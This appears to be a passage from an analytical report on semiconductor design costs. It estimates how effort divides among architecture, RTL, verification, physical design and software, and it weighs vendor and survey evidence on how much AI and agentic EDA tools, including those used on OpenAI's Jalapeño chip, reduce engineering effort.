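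In the model, output per engineer rises thirteenfold from 2001 to 2011, or 29% a year. Reusing larger blocks and repeating identical cores accounts for a factor of six, which leaves a factor of 2.2, or about 8% a year, for better tools and methods.

### Repeat designs on the same node

Semico's work on repeat designs comes closest to separating the cost of a node from the cost of a larger chip. According to CDRinfo, the firm estimated in 2013 that the cost of a high-performance SoC designed repeatedly at 45nm would fall by 12.7% a year until 14nm became available. At that rate, the cost halves in about five years. It falls as engineers learn the design rules, the design kit stops changing, and each project produces blocks and tests that the next can reuse.

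Moving to a new node can therefore cost more, relative to staying on the old one, than the charts suggest. Semico expected the cost of a design to rise 31% from 20nm to 14nm. If 14nm arrived two years after 20nm, and 20nm designs became cheaper as fast as 45nm designs did, a repeat design at 20nm would by then cost 24% less than the first. A first design at 14nm would therefore cost 72% more than a repeat design at 20nm (1.31 ÷ 0.76 = 1.72).

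Semico's *Impact Of Rising SoC Design Costs On Innovation* found that the time between the first companies adopting a node and the next group following had lengthened, because many couldn't afford the most advanced processes. It also found that the number of designs derived from an earlier chip was growing much faster than the number of first-time designs.

Large companies can spread the cost of moving to a new process over several products. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists nine Apple chips on TSMC's 3nm processes, from the A17 Pro to the M4 Max. If learning the process and adapting shared blocks cost Apple $180 million, that would add only $20 million to each chip's design cost. The article suggests that the $725 million estimate for 2nm also covers a platform with several chips. This conflicts with Shilov's account of the IBS model, in which the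 estimate is for a single, fairly large chip. But if the $725 million did cover nine chips, the average design cost would be about $81 million per chip, only slightly more than the start-ups spent at 7nm.

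## How the work divides among architecture, RTL, verification, physical design and software

Shilov reports that IBS's estimate of $725 million for a 2nm chip includes about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification.

| Part of the IBS estimate | Cost | Share of total | Share without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $314 million | 43% | – |
| Verification | $154 million | 21% | 37% |
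| Everything else | $257 million | 35% | 63% |

At $400,000 per person-year for pay, overhead and tools, the verification budget covers 385 person-years, or nearly 130 people for three years. Shilov gives no amounts for the activities that share the remaining $257 million, such as architecture and physical design. Palma and colleagues don't include writing RTL in their list of cost items for the earlier IBS series, so IBS must count it under another heading, probably architecture or verification.

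The breakdown describes an imaginary company with no IP of its own. For real projects, the best evidence is a survey of engineers that Siemens EDA has run with Wilson Research Group about every two years since 2007.

### Time and staff spent on verification

Verification took roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. Of the 604 survey participants, 320 worked on custom chips (IC/ASIC) and 284 on FPGA designs.

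The amount of verification varies widely between projects. Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler*, an article on the 2020 survey, explains that projects with little verification typically combine existing, already verified blocks, while those with the most often contain a lot of new logic.

Verification teams have grown much faster than design teams. Harry Foster reports in Siemens' *Part 8*, a post on the 2020 results, that demand for verification engineers on custom chips grew 6.8% a year from 2007 to 2020, compared with about 3% for design engineers. Over those 13 years, the number of verification engineers rose 135% and the number of designers 47%. By 2020, the average project had as many verification engineers as designers at its peak, which implies about six for every ten designers in 2007. Five verification engineers per designer is not unusual on processor projects.

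According to Siemens, the 2022 survey found slightly lower annual growth rates of 6.2% for verifiers and 2.7% for designers. SemiWiki's account of a talk by Foster gives total growth of 144% for verifiers and 50% for designers between 2014 and 2022. Those totals fit the annual rates only if the count starts in 2007, so the 2014 date is probably a mistake. Growth of 144% since 2014 would mean that verification staff had grown by almost 12% a year.

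These averages describe projects much smaller than the design of a leading-edge SoC. According to another SemiWiki article, the average project in 2022 had about 12 designers and 12 verifiers at its peak. In 2020, only 36% of custom-chip projects had more than 80 million logic gates, and about a third had fewer than a million. A team of hundreds of engineers could divide its work differently, and the five-to-one ratio in processor projects suggests that some large chips need far more verification than average.

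### Where the 70% figure comes from

People in the industry often say that verification takes 70% of the work. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total project effort, depending on the design, and SemiWiki's article on the 2022 survey says its share of time has stayed at about 70% since 2008. In the 2026 survey, verification took half of project time, well below both figures.

In Siemens' *Effort Spent On Verification (Continued)* (2013), Foster writes that there is no simple answer to how much effort a project spends on verification, because design engineers do some of it too. Designers spent 47% of their time on verification in 2020 and 49% in 2022.

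The survey's averages can be combined to estimate the total. If a project has ten designers and ten verifiers, all the verifiers' hours count, plus 47% of the designers':

(10 + 4.7) ÷ 20 = 73.5%

This is calculated from the survey's averages, not measured in the survey. The calculation assumes that both groups work on the project for the same length of time, although the survey compares only their peak headcounts. It also treats all design engineers as RTL designers.

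In 2007 there were six verifiers for every ten designers. If designers spent the same part of their time on verification then, verification's share would have been about 67%. The 70% figure could therefore have stayed roughly right for years while the number of verifiers more than doubled.

Project time and engineering effort are different measures. A team that spends half its schedule on verification can put more than half its hours into it if more people work during that half. The 73.5% also leaves out architects, physical designers and programmers, so it can't be the share of a whole project.

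### Architecture, RTL and physical design

Shares for the other hardware activities are harder to find. Wong and colleagues say that most engineering hours in the design flow go into writing and verifying RTL. Architecture and physical design together must then take less than half.

The table shows how work could divide in a hypothetical team of 100 hardware engineers, with five architects, 35 RTL designers, 35 verifiers and 25 physical designers, all working for the same length of time. The numbers of architects and physical designers are assumptions. The hours for verification include 47% of the RTL designers' time. The last column uses the San Diego rates that Khazraee and colleagues assumed for pay, overhead and tools, which were $238,000 a year for an RTL engineer and $397,000 for a physical designer. It applies the RTL rate to architects and verifiers too.

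| Activity | Engineers | Share of hours | Share of pay and tool costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 5 | 5% | 4% |
| RTL design | 35 | 19% | 16% |
| Verification | 35 | 51% | 44% |
| Physical design | 25 | 25% | 36% |

Verification's share depends on how many physical designers the project needs. With 40 RTL designers, 40 verifiers and 15 physical designers, verification would take 59% of the hours. With 30 RTL designers, 30 verifiers and 35 physical designers, it would take 44%.

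Physical design takes a larger share of the money than of the hours because its software licenses cost five times as much. Verification's share falls further once the hardware budget also includes IP, masks and prototypes. If these make up 15% of the budget, verification accounts for 37%, the same as in the IBS estimate. The 70% claim, the survey results and the IBS figure could therefore all describe the same project.

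The match is partly a coincidence, because the table leaves out much of the computing that verification needs. Wong and colleagues report that a single chip's design and test data can fill several petabytes of disk space, and that companies rent cloud servers before tape-out because their own usually don't have enough capacity. Emulators cost even more. The industry's trade association estimated sales of emulation and FPGA prototyping systems at $650.6 million in 2019, and teams working on the largest designs were the most likely to use emulation.

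Architecture takes a small share of the engineering hours, but mistakes at this stage can be expensive. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins, new versions of a chip made after its first tape-out, come from design errors due to changes in the specification. He attributes these errors to somebody misunderstanding the specification. An extra month of work for five architects costs about $100,000 at the table's rate, while a new mask set for a leading-edge chip costs tens of millions of dollars.

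Physical design can also take a much larger share when a company moves an existing chip to a new node. If the team in the table had to repeat all of its physical design work but only a quarter of its other work, physical design would account for 57% of the hours.

### Debugging

Verification engineers spend more time on debugging than on anything else. The 2022 survey divided their time as follows:

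| Task | Share of verification engineers' time |
|---|---|
| Debugging | 47% |
| Creating tests and running simulations | 21% |
| Building testbenches | 15% |
| Planning tests | 13% |
| Other | 5% |

SemiWiki's article on the survey lists the 47% as test planning and the 13% as debugging. It almost certainly swaps the two, because Foster gave 47% for debugging in the talk and Siemens names debugging as the largest task.

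In the 100-person team, verifiers would spend about 16 person-years on debugging for every 19 that RTL designers spend on design. A failed test shows only that the chip's output differs from the expected output. The engineer has to trace the wrong value back through the logic, often over many clock cycles, to find where it first appeared. The fault may be in the RTL, the testbench, the model that supplies the expected results or the specification.

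New code needs so much of this work because it contains many bugs. According to SemiWiki's account of Foster's talk, industry experience suggests 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, whatever the language. A design with 100,000 lines of new RTL would start with 1,500 to 5,000 bugs. A higher-level language may need only 100 lines for what takes 1,000 in RTL, which would reduce the number of bugs by about 90%. About 30% of custom-chip projects reportedly used such languages, which Foster attributed mainly to their popularity in signal processing.

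Debugging is also hard to schedule because, according to Siemens, the time it takes varies so widely between projects that managers can't rely on the last one to plan the next. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that debugging is among the leading uses of AI in verification, although only 9.0% of participants in the 2026 survey described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work.

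Teams that run out of time may leave unusual cases untested. Ashish Darbari of the verification company Axiomise told Semiconductor Engineering that within two or three weeks of joining a project, Axiomise engineers repeatedly find faults in how designs handle errors.

### First-silicon success

Despite all this work, few chips go into production from their first manufactured version, and the share has fallen sharply.

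| Survey | First-silicon success | How Siemens EDA found participants |
|---|---|---|
| Typical result before 2022 | About 30% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | Outside provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Outside provider |

The change in recruitment makes it hard to compare results across the whole period. Until 2022, Siemens EDA drew participants from industry lists, including members of its Verification Academy website. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that in 2024 Siemens EDA switched to a company that supplies survey participants, and screened them for relevant experience. This seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems. They might be more aware of failures than engineers who work on one block, so some of the drop from 24% to 14% could come from asking different people.

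The fall from 14% to 5% should be more reliable, because both surveys used the new method. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* says that the 2024 participants came from industry lists. If that were right, the method would have changed between 2024 and 2026, and this fall would be the doubtful one. The later paper is probably correct, since it was written to explain the change in method. It also acknowledges that unusually many participants skipped certain questions in 2024.

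The 2026 figure of 5% represents only 16 successes among 320 participants. In a random sample of 320, chance could move the result by about 2.4 percentage points in either direction. Even 7.4% would be only about half the 2024 figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A change in the kinds of projects might explain it, because the 2026 survey had particularly strong participation from people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators.

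Foster says the survey doesn't establish a cause. One possibility is that more failures now come from how parts of a system interact. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct and the software starts on an emulator. More verification of individual blocks wouldn't catch that kind of fault.

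Inexperience may also contribute. Siemens argues that companies new to chip design lack the knowledge established firms have built up over decades, such as which rare cases tend to cause trouble. Software companies are used to releasing a product quickly and fixing it later, but fixing a chip after release is far more expensive than fixing software.

Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to Schirrmeister. Some respins need only a few new masks, but even a minor revision counts as a failure of the first version in the survey's success rate. A low success rate therefore doesn't mean that 95% of projects suffer an expensive surprise.

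### Why the split differs between chips

An accelerator with many copies of one unit needs relatively little RTL and physical design work for its size. If 80 of a chip's 100 layout blocks are identical, engineers lay out only 21 distinct blocks. At one or two engineers per block, the ratio used earlier to explain Sondrel's team size, the layout takes 21 to 42 people instead of 100 to 200.

The savings in verification are smaller. Testing the repeated unit once covers every copy, but the whole chip may still behave in unexpected ways when thousands of copies compete for memory. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that the complex workloads on accelerators introduce behavior that engineers can't fully predict and don't know how to describe precisely. This makes it hard to specify the correct result for a test. Software probably takes a larger share of the total than on other chips, because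 a new accelerator needs its own compiler and libraries.

A phone SoC contains many different blocks, most of them licensed or reused. Their suppliers have already verified them separately, so the team's work shifts toward checking that they function together. For example, blocks often run on separate clocks, and a signal crossing between them can arrive just as the receiving register is reading it. In 2022, 93% of custom-chip designs had clocks that were not synchronized with each other. SemiWiki's *Average silicon design cost for SoCs across all geometries* reports Semico's forecast that the cost of integrating IP would grow 56.8% a year through the 5nm node.

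Physical design also takes more work on a phone SoC than on an accelerator with the same number of blocks, because fewer layouts repeat. The company can build its software on an existing operating system, but it has to supply drivers for the camera, graphics, audio and other hardware.

Server processors probably have the highest share of verification. Their customers can run almost any program, including old ones, and dozens of cores have to agree on the contents of the memory they share. With five verifiers for each designer, verification would take 91% of the two groups' hours, assuming designers still spent 47% of their time on it:

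(5 + 0.47) ÷ 6 = 91%

This work can continue long after the first tape-out, as it did on Intel's Sapphire Rapids. Wong and colleagues report that the long-delayed chip reached version E5. The letter changes with each major revision and the number with each minor one, so if Intel used every letter from A to E, it made four major revisions and several minor ones. Software takes a smaller share of the work on such a chip because operating systems and compilers for Intel's instruction set already exist.

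### Whether software belongs to the chip

Software's share of the total is fairly similar across the estimates that separate it from hardware, even though they come from different years and describe different chips.

| Estimate | Hardware | Software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS, consumer SoC, 2011 | $25.7 million | $14.1 million | 35% |
| Gartner, 10nm SoC | $120 million | $72 million | 38% |
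| IBS, 2nm chip | $411 million | $314 million | 43% |

Semico gave software an even larger share. According to Design & Reuse's *SoC Silicon and Software Design Cost Analysis* (2013), the firm believed software had become the largest part of the effort to create an SoC. Semico later forecast that software costs for its most complex class of SoC would grow by 51.1% a year through the 2nm node, doubling about every 20 months. That is hard to reconcile with the IBS figures, where the total rises by only 23%, from $590 million for 3nm (estimated in 2022) to an estimated $725 million for 2nm.

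The meaning of "software" varies among these estimates. According to Electronic Design, ITRS counted the software a chip needs to work, such as drivers and firmware. Palma and colleagues mention only firmware.

ETNews writes that software and IP account for half of the initial design cost, but it attributes the rise in software costs to the growing number of licenses for EDA tools, which engineers use to design the chip. IBS is unlikely to mean EDA licenses when it refers to software. Khazraee and colleagues assumed that a physical designer's tools cost $240,000 a year. At that price, $314 million would pay for a year of licenses for about 1,300 engineers, several times the number of physical designers on a project with a few hundred engineers.

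One reason to count software as part of a chip's cost is that customers can't use the chip without it. A company that budgets only for the hardware of a new accelerator may get a working chip that can't run anyone's models. Arm's estimate of $500 million to $700 million for a 2nm project includes software, as does SemiAnalysis's estimate for the start-ups' 7nm chips.

Hardware and software work are also hard to separate. Programmers who run their code on an emulator are testing the RTL too, so their hours could reasonably count as either.

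Much of the software outlasts the chip, which is an argument against charging all of it to one project. For example, $100 million of IBS's $314 million for software might pay for firmware and drivers that only this chip can use, and the other $214 million for a compiler and libraries that will serve three generations. Split evenly, the compiler and libraries would cost each generation about $71 million. The chip's software would then cost $171 million and the whole project $582 million. For the same amount of work, software's share would fall from 43% to 29%, and verification's would rise from 21% to 26%.

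For an investor in a company's first chip, the full $725 million is the better figure, because the company has to pay for the compiler before it knows whether there will be a second generation. To compare the engineering effort in two chips, it makes more sense to include only the software the company would not have written without each chip, such as its firmware, its drivers and the compiler changes its new features require. By that rule, a company's first accelerator is much more expensive than its second, even if both need the same amount of hardware work.

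## What AI design tools have done to engineering effort so far

AI tools now help with every stage of chip design, and vendors report that some tasks take a fiftieth of the time they used to. But no company appears to have reported designing a leading-edge chip with a smaller team or budget than a comparable earlier chip needed. Most published gains are for single tasks, and most of the figures come from the vendors.

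### Tuning and placing the layout

Synopsys launched its first AI design tool, DSO.ai, in 2020. Layout software has many settings, such as how densely to pack the gates and how much power to trade for speed. Engineers used to choose the settings, wait for the result, change a few and try again. DSO.ai runs many layouts and picks the next settings to try using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward.

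Synopsys' *How AI Revolutionized EDA Tools and Silicon Chip Design*, from about 2023, reports more than 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai. Customers told the company that their productivity had tripled and their chips used up to 25% less power. In March 2023, Synopsys added VSO.ai for verification and TSO.ai for testing.

These were real chips, but "productivity" could mean several things. If it covered everything physical designers do, the hypothetical team of 100 engineers would need about eight physical designers instead of 25. It more likely describes the search for good settings, which one engineer can now supervise on several blocks at once. Engineers still have to plan the power grid, divide up the die and fix whatever fails at signoff. The power savings are easier to interpret, but they don't reduce the work of designing the chip.

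Google's research on layout shows how much such results depend on what the tools are compared with. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to place macros (memories and other large blocks) in a layout. They tested the method on blocks from Google's AI accelerators and reported that in under six hours it produced floor plans that matched or beat those of human engineers on power, speed and area.

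Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They rebuilt the unreleased parts of Google's method and ran it on public designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that improve the layout, generally did better than Google's method. Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair because Cheng's team had used much less computing power and hadn't first trained the system on other layouts.

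Both results could be right if the method's advantage comes from training on similar blocks. Google can train it on layouts from its earlier accelerators, while a company with a single chip has little to train it on. Google has since used the method on several generations of accelerators and reported shorter wires than its engineers achieved, but it has not reported needing fewer physical designers.

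The newest layout tools are agents. An agent is a program built around an AI model that plans a series of steps, runs other software to carry them out and uses the results to decide what to do next. *3nm SoC Design Gains Agentic AI via Cadence and Socionext* (Hart, 2026) describes the most advanced project that a customer has announced. Socionext, which designs custom SoCs, said on October 20, 2026 that it was using Cadence's InnoStack agent for the physical design of a large 3nm chip. The agent works inside Cadence's existing layout software and takes over the repetitive cycles of adjusting placement, routing, timing and power.

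Socionext had already used agents in front-end design, where they helped engineers analyze results and find relevant information from earlier work. It expects the layout agent to improve quality and schedule but has published no cycle times. According to Hart, no EDA vendor has published independent data on how well agents complete a 3nm layout.

Synopsys has a competing agent that tunes and completes layouts on Microsoft's cloud. In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) described its initial results only as improved "quality of results", the industry's term for a layout's speed, power and area. These measures don't include engineering hours, so a block could come out 5% smaller and still take as many hours of engineering as before.

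Foundries are also adopting AI agents. Wang (2026), in *Rapidus taps Cadence AI agents to speed 2nm chip design*, reports that the Japanese foundry Rapidus is adding Cadence's agents to its design platform, hoping shorter projects will attract customers to its planned 2nm process. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*, describes a TSMC kit that combines agents with the foundry's own expertise and is meant to speed up development as nodes get more complex.

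TSMC's kit could help small companies the most. With an ordinary design kit, engineers have to learn from experience which layouts often break the foundry's rules and how to fix them. A foundry has seen many customers make the same mistakes. If its agent can pass on that knowledge, a start-up's first 2nm layout might need fewer attempts, but so far this is only a promise about future projects.

### How an agent system works

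Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all sell agents that work in a loop with established EDA software. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* lists the steps for its verification agent, from interpreting the specification, through writing RTL and tests, to correcting failures. Suppose such a system is working on a small block, a buffer that holds up to 16 data packets.

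1. A coordinating agent reads the specification, any existing RTL and tests, and the engineer's goals. It divides the job into tasks and gives each to a specialized agent.
2. One agent writes the RTL. Another writes a test plan, which includes filling the buffer and then trying to add a 17th packet, and builds the testbench.
3. The system runs an ordinary simulator on the RTL and collects the error messages, signal values and coverage data.
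4. A test fails because a packet disappears when one arrives and another leaves during the same clock cycle. A debugging agent traces the lost packet back to a counter that handles only one of the two events.
5. The system corrects the counter, repeats the failed test and then runs all the others, in case the change has broken something else.
6. The coverage data show that no test has reset the buffer while it was full. An agent writes one, and the loop continues until the block meets its coverage target or an engineer has to make a decision.

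Earlier AI assistants could do the second step, but an engineer had to run the simulator and interpret the result. According to Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*, the new agents have to interpret intermediate results, respond to failures and choose the next operation themselves. Companies can set checkpoints where the work stops for human review.

Synopsys sells these agents on a platform called Autopilot, announced in September 2026. The platform coordinates the agents, stores what they have learned about a design and controls what data they can access (Design & Reuse, *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*). It has seven specialized agents, which can work alongside a customer's own models and agents (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Two days after the launch, Synopsys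 (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI under the name GPT-Synopsys.

*Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that Cadence divides the work among four products: ChipStack for verification, InnoStack for digital layout, ViraStack for custom and analog circuits, and AuraStack for circuit boards and advanced packages. Siemens introduced its Fuse EDA AI Agent in March 2026 as a single layer that coordinates tools from RTL generation to signoff, because a design flow uses dozens of systems with different data formats, often from several vendors.

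Siemens puts the most emphasis on checking. Burke reports that the company's agents continually test their decisions against conventional, physics-based EDA software instead of trusting the AI model's output. The other vendors' agents also depend on such software, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026).

Chip design suits agents in one respect, since a simulator or timing analyzer can reject a wrong answer at once. But a simulator can only compare the design with the expected results it is given. If an AI system misreads the specification and bases both the RTL and the expected results on that misreading, every test will pass. A person who reads the specification independently might notice the mistake, so automating both jobs could remove a safeguard unless engineers review the test plan or keep the two agents' work separate.

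### The claims for verification

Several of the published figures for verification come from Synopsys. In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated an agent, developed with Nvidia, that handles the whole verification loop. Synopsys (2025) reported results from a customer's formal verification work, and Synopsys' *AgentEngineer Your AI Coworker* describes what early users of its agents achieved. The table also includes figures for layout tuning and rival tools.

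| Task | Reported gain | Who reported it | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | 35% higher productivity | Synopsys, from an unnamed AI infrastructure company | Work in which the team validated ten components in ten days |
| Debugging | 25–40% shorter cycle | Synopsys | Early evaluations on unnamed designs |
| Front-end design and verification | Up to 2 times the productivity, 5 times in select cases | Synopsys, from customers | Early projects |
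| Layout tuning | 3 times the productivity | Synopsys, from customers | Commercial chips designed with DSO.ai |
| Characterizing cell libraries | More than 10 times faster | Siemens, cited by Burke | One Siemens tool |
| RTL validation | More than 40 times faster | Cadence, cited by Burke | ChipStack |
| Whole verification loop | Up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage | Synopsys | A demonstration on an unnamed design |

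The gains range from about a third to a factor of 50, partly because they are measures of different things. A 35% rise in productivity means that the same work takes 26% less time (1 ÷ 1.35 = 0.74). This figure is for engineers using a new tool in their jobs, so it includes the time they spend checking the tool's output. The factor of 50 compares an agent's running time with the time people would have needed.

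Synopsys writes that the agent compresses weeks of manual labor into hours. This fits its claimed speedup of "up to" 50 times, since four 40-hour weeks of work would take 3.2 hours at that speed. But 50 times was the best result, and Synopsys describes the baseline only as traditional workflows without its agents. A customer can't tell how many engineers the baseline involved, how experienced they were or how large the design was.

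The 20% coverage improvement is ambiguous too. If coverage started at 70%, it could have risen to 84% or 90%. The last part of coverage is the slowest to reach, so the difference could be weeks of work.

When Synopsys launched Autopilot, it listed verification up to 50 times faster alongside a 30% productivity boost, according to Design & Reuse. These figures would conflict if both applied to a whole project. In the hypothetical team of 100, verification takes 51% of the hours. Making all of it 50 times faster would reduce the total to half:

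0.49 + (0.51 ÷ 50) = 0.50

Output per engineer would double, but a 30% boost reduces the hours by only 23%. Most likely, the factor of 50 applies to a small part of verification, or the 30% comes from a different task. Either way, the factor of 50 shouldn't be used to estimate a project's staffing.

The debugging result is more useful because it gives a range and concerns the largest part of a verification engineer's job, at 47% of their hours. If a 25 to 40% shorter debugging cycle cuts those hours by the same proportion, engineers would save 12 to 19% of their total time. The hypothetical team's 35 verifiers would save between four and seven person-years each year. The actual saving could be smaller, because a debugging cycle includes time when the engineer works on something else while a simulation runs.

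Customers have said less about their own results. In July 2026, AMD was evaluating Synopsys' agents for its next generation of products. AMD engineer Alex Starr said this kind of AI was helping to improve design speed and quality, but gave no numbers. A memory team at STMicroelectronics credited a Siemens tool with saving weeks of debugging, according to Burke. Nvidia's engineers were using Cadence's AuraStack on the company's own systems. These are stronger endorsements than a vendor's demonstration because the companies have chips to finish, but Nvidia and AMD also work with the vendors to develop or promote the tools.

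Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, argues that this demand from chipmakers shows the change is more than marketing, but still wants to see named customers and audited baselines behind the factor of 50. Futurum works for many technology companies, including some in the article, so its request for better evidence is more credible than its enthusiasm.

### Benchmarks and complete processors

Benchmarks show more clearly what AI models can do alone, because every model gets the same problems. In 2025, Nvidia introduced one of the most demanding benchmarks for hardware code, Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems, with 783 problems. (Verilog is the language SystemVerilog developed from.) Models have to write and repair RTL, build testbenches and answer questions about designs. In the original tests, no model solved more than 34% of the code-generation problems on its first attempt.

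Those tests predate the models and agents of 2026. Burke reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra now leads openly available models on the benchmark when run through an agent called ACE-RTL. Synopsys uses the same model in its verification agent. Agents have an advantage over a model that makes a single attempt because they can run the code, read the errors and try again.

A benchmark problem is still much smaller than a chip, and it comes with a precise specification and a test for whether the answer is right. On a real project, engineers spend much of their time working out the specification and deciding what to test.

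Agents have also designed a complete small processor. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper from the start-up Verkor, describes an agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into a finished processor layout in 12 hours. The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, and timing analysis showed that it could run at 1.48 GHz.

Nobody has manufactured that version. Verkor used ASAP7, a set of rules and cells that researchers created to imitate a 7nm process, and no foundry makes chips with it. The result shows that an agent can carry out the whole sequence of design steps on a small block, but it doesn't cover the problems that appear in silicon.

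Size is the larger difference from commercial work. The processor supports only basic 32-bit integer instructions, and cores of this kind typically have tens of thousands of gates. More than a third of the custom chips in Siemens EDA's 2020 survey had over 80 million gates, at least 800 times as many. RISC-V also has public documentation, open-source test suites and many existing designs that an AI model could have learned from. A company's new accelerator has none of these, and its blocks have to work together.

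Cognichip, a start-up, aims to do the same for commercial designs with Artificial Chip Intelligence, a system it launched in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports the company's claim that the system cuts design times from months to days. Because chip companies keep most real designs secret, Cognichip trained its own models on more than ten million examples, some designed by the company and some generated by software.

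The system can compare several architectures, write the RTL for each, estimate its speed, power and area, and verify it. Engineers then choose a version. This could change architecture work more than faster coding would. Architects normally compare options in simplified models because writing RTL for every candidate would take too long. With working RTL for five candidates, they could choose using much better estimates.

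Stelios Diamantidis, Cognichip's chief product officer, told Tom's Hardware that the system verifies its own work so that the designer doesn't have to become "a verification engine". The listed steps take a design from specification to optimized RTL, so the "months to days" claim seems to describe logic design and its verification, probably for one block or a small chip. It leaves out most of the physical design, signoff and software work on a leading-edge SoC.

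### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

OpenAI's inference chip is the best public example of AI helping on a whole leading-edge project. The chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is the fastest development of any advanced, high-performance custom chip. OpenAI attributes the speed to close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's experience, and the use of its own models on "parts of the design and optimization process".

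OpenAI later said that its models explored different implementations, shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. Richard Ho, who leads the hardware program, said engineers launched hundreds of agents for verification, timing and area optimization, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Ho also cautioned that hardware is much less straightforward for agents than ordinary coding. A programmer can compile and test a change in minutes, but a change to RTL may pass simulation and then fail hours later, when the layout tool finds that a wire is too long.

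The only published measurements from the design stage are of area. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI made the matrix engines, which do most of the calculations for AI models, 10% smaller than their initial version. It made the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, 8% smaller than theirs. OpenAI said the revised blocks were also faster and used less power.

These savings are valuable on a die that is as large as the lithography machine allows. If the matrix engines filled 40% of the 850 mm² compute die, shrinking them by 10% would free about 34 mm² for other circuits. A smaller block improves the product, but it reduces engineering effort only if people would otherwise have done the same optimization.

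Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that engineers gave OpenAI's models components people had already optimized, and that the models found further improvements that would have taken human designers weeks. If the models saved one engineer a month on each of 50 components, they would have saved about four person-years, or 2 to 4% of the 115 to 250 person-years that the chip project probably took. The calendar time saved could matter more, since a team with a fixed tape-out date would have had to leave out many of these improvements.

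It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the nine-month timeline. Shan and colleagues take the timeline as proof that AI is accelerating chip design, although they also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear whether the companies used AI extensively. The second view is closer to the evidence, because an experienced team working with Broadcom on a chip made largely of repeated units would have been fast anyway, and nobody has estimated how long the same team would have taken without AI.

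The project also provides little evidence about the newest models, because OpenAI taped out the chip in November 2025. OpenAI says earlier generations of its models helped design the chip, and the latest ones are helping to program the finished chip. Engineers designing the second-generation chip have better tools than those who designed the first.

The evidence is stronger for software. Accelerators run kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large matrices. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those OpenAI's experts had written for the same chip. This comparison is unusually good because it has a named design and a human baseline, but OpenAI chose the parts, and the figure doesn't apply to the whole model.

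OpenAI also used AI to get three models it had not originally planned to support running at high performance within two months. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, report that OpenAI had no kernels for one of DeepSeek's main techniques until it began preparing for their benchmark. OpenAI's coding agent then wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. Some Jalapeño kernels run to about 3,000 lines, so writing them would have taken specialists considerable work.

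During the tests, the team more than doubled throughput under some conditions in less than two weeks, and within eight days it went from running a model on eight chips to running it on 32. Shan and colleagues think that OpenAI's software progressed faster than Nvidia's for Rubin, an accelerator that taped out a month earlier. They couldn't test the two in the same way because Nvidia hadn't given them the same access.

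If these results hold up on other accelerators, they matter for design cost because software makes up 35 to 43% of it in the estimates that count software separately. But kernels are only part of that software, and much of this work came after tape-out. OpenAI had also designed the chip to be predictable for AI to program, so a company with an older, more complicated architecture may gain less.

### How widely engineers use AI

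The 2026 Siemens EDA survey is the broadest evidence from users rather than vendors, although Siemens also sells verification tools. It was the first edition to publish results on AI. Of the 604 participants, 82.8% used AI beyond evaluations and pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because the survey counted established machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, along with newer generative models. A team that had used the same software for years to choose which tests to run would count as an AI user. Participants also answered for their most important current project, so the figure doesn't show how many of a company's projects use AI.

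Teams used AI most often for debugging, writing testbenches and tests, and analyzing coverage. The agent's loop includes these same tasks, but in most teams engineers still carry the work from one task to the next themselves. An engineer might ask an assistant to explain a failed test, fix the RTL by hand, and then start the next simulation in a separate program. The assistant saves time on the explanation, but the engineer still has to be involved in every step.

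The main barriers were:

- integrating AI with existing tools and workflows
- the availability and quality of data
- trust in the results, or the ability to explain them

Cost was not one of the main barriers, which makes sense when an engineer and their tools cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and a late bug can require new masks. Integration is difficult because many companies combine several vendors' software with their own scripts, written over many years. Data is a problem because the most useful examples, such as old bugs and their fixes, are confidential and often poorly labeled. A company may have thousands of bug reports with no record of which line of RTL was at fault.

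Trust affects how much time AI can save. If an engineer has to check every step of an AI's explanation for a bug, the check may take nearly as long as finding the bug. The participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits they had noticed, but their answers don't measure either one. Siemens EDA recommends that companies track results such as the time needed to find a bug's cause, but few have published such data.

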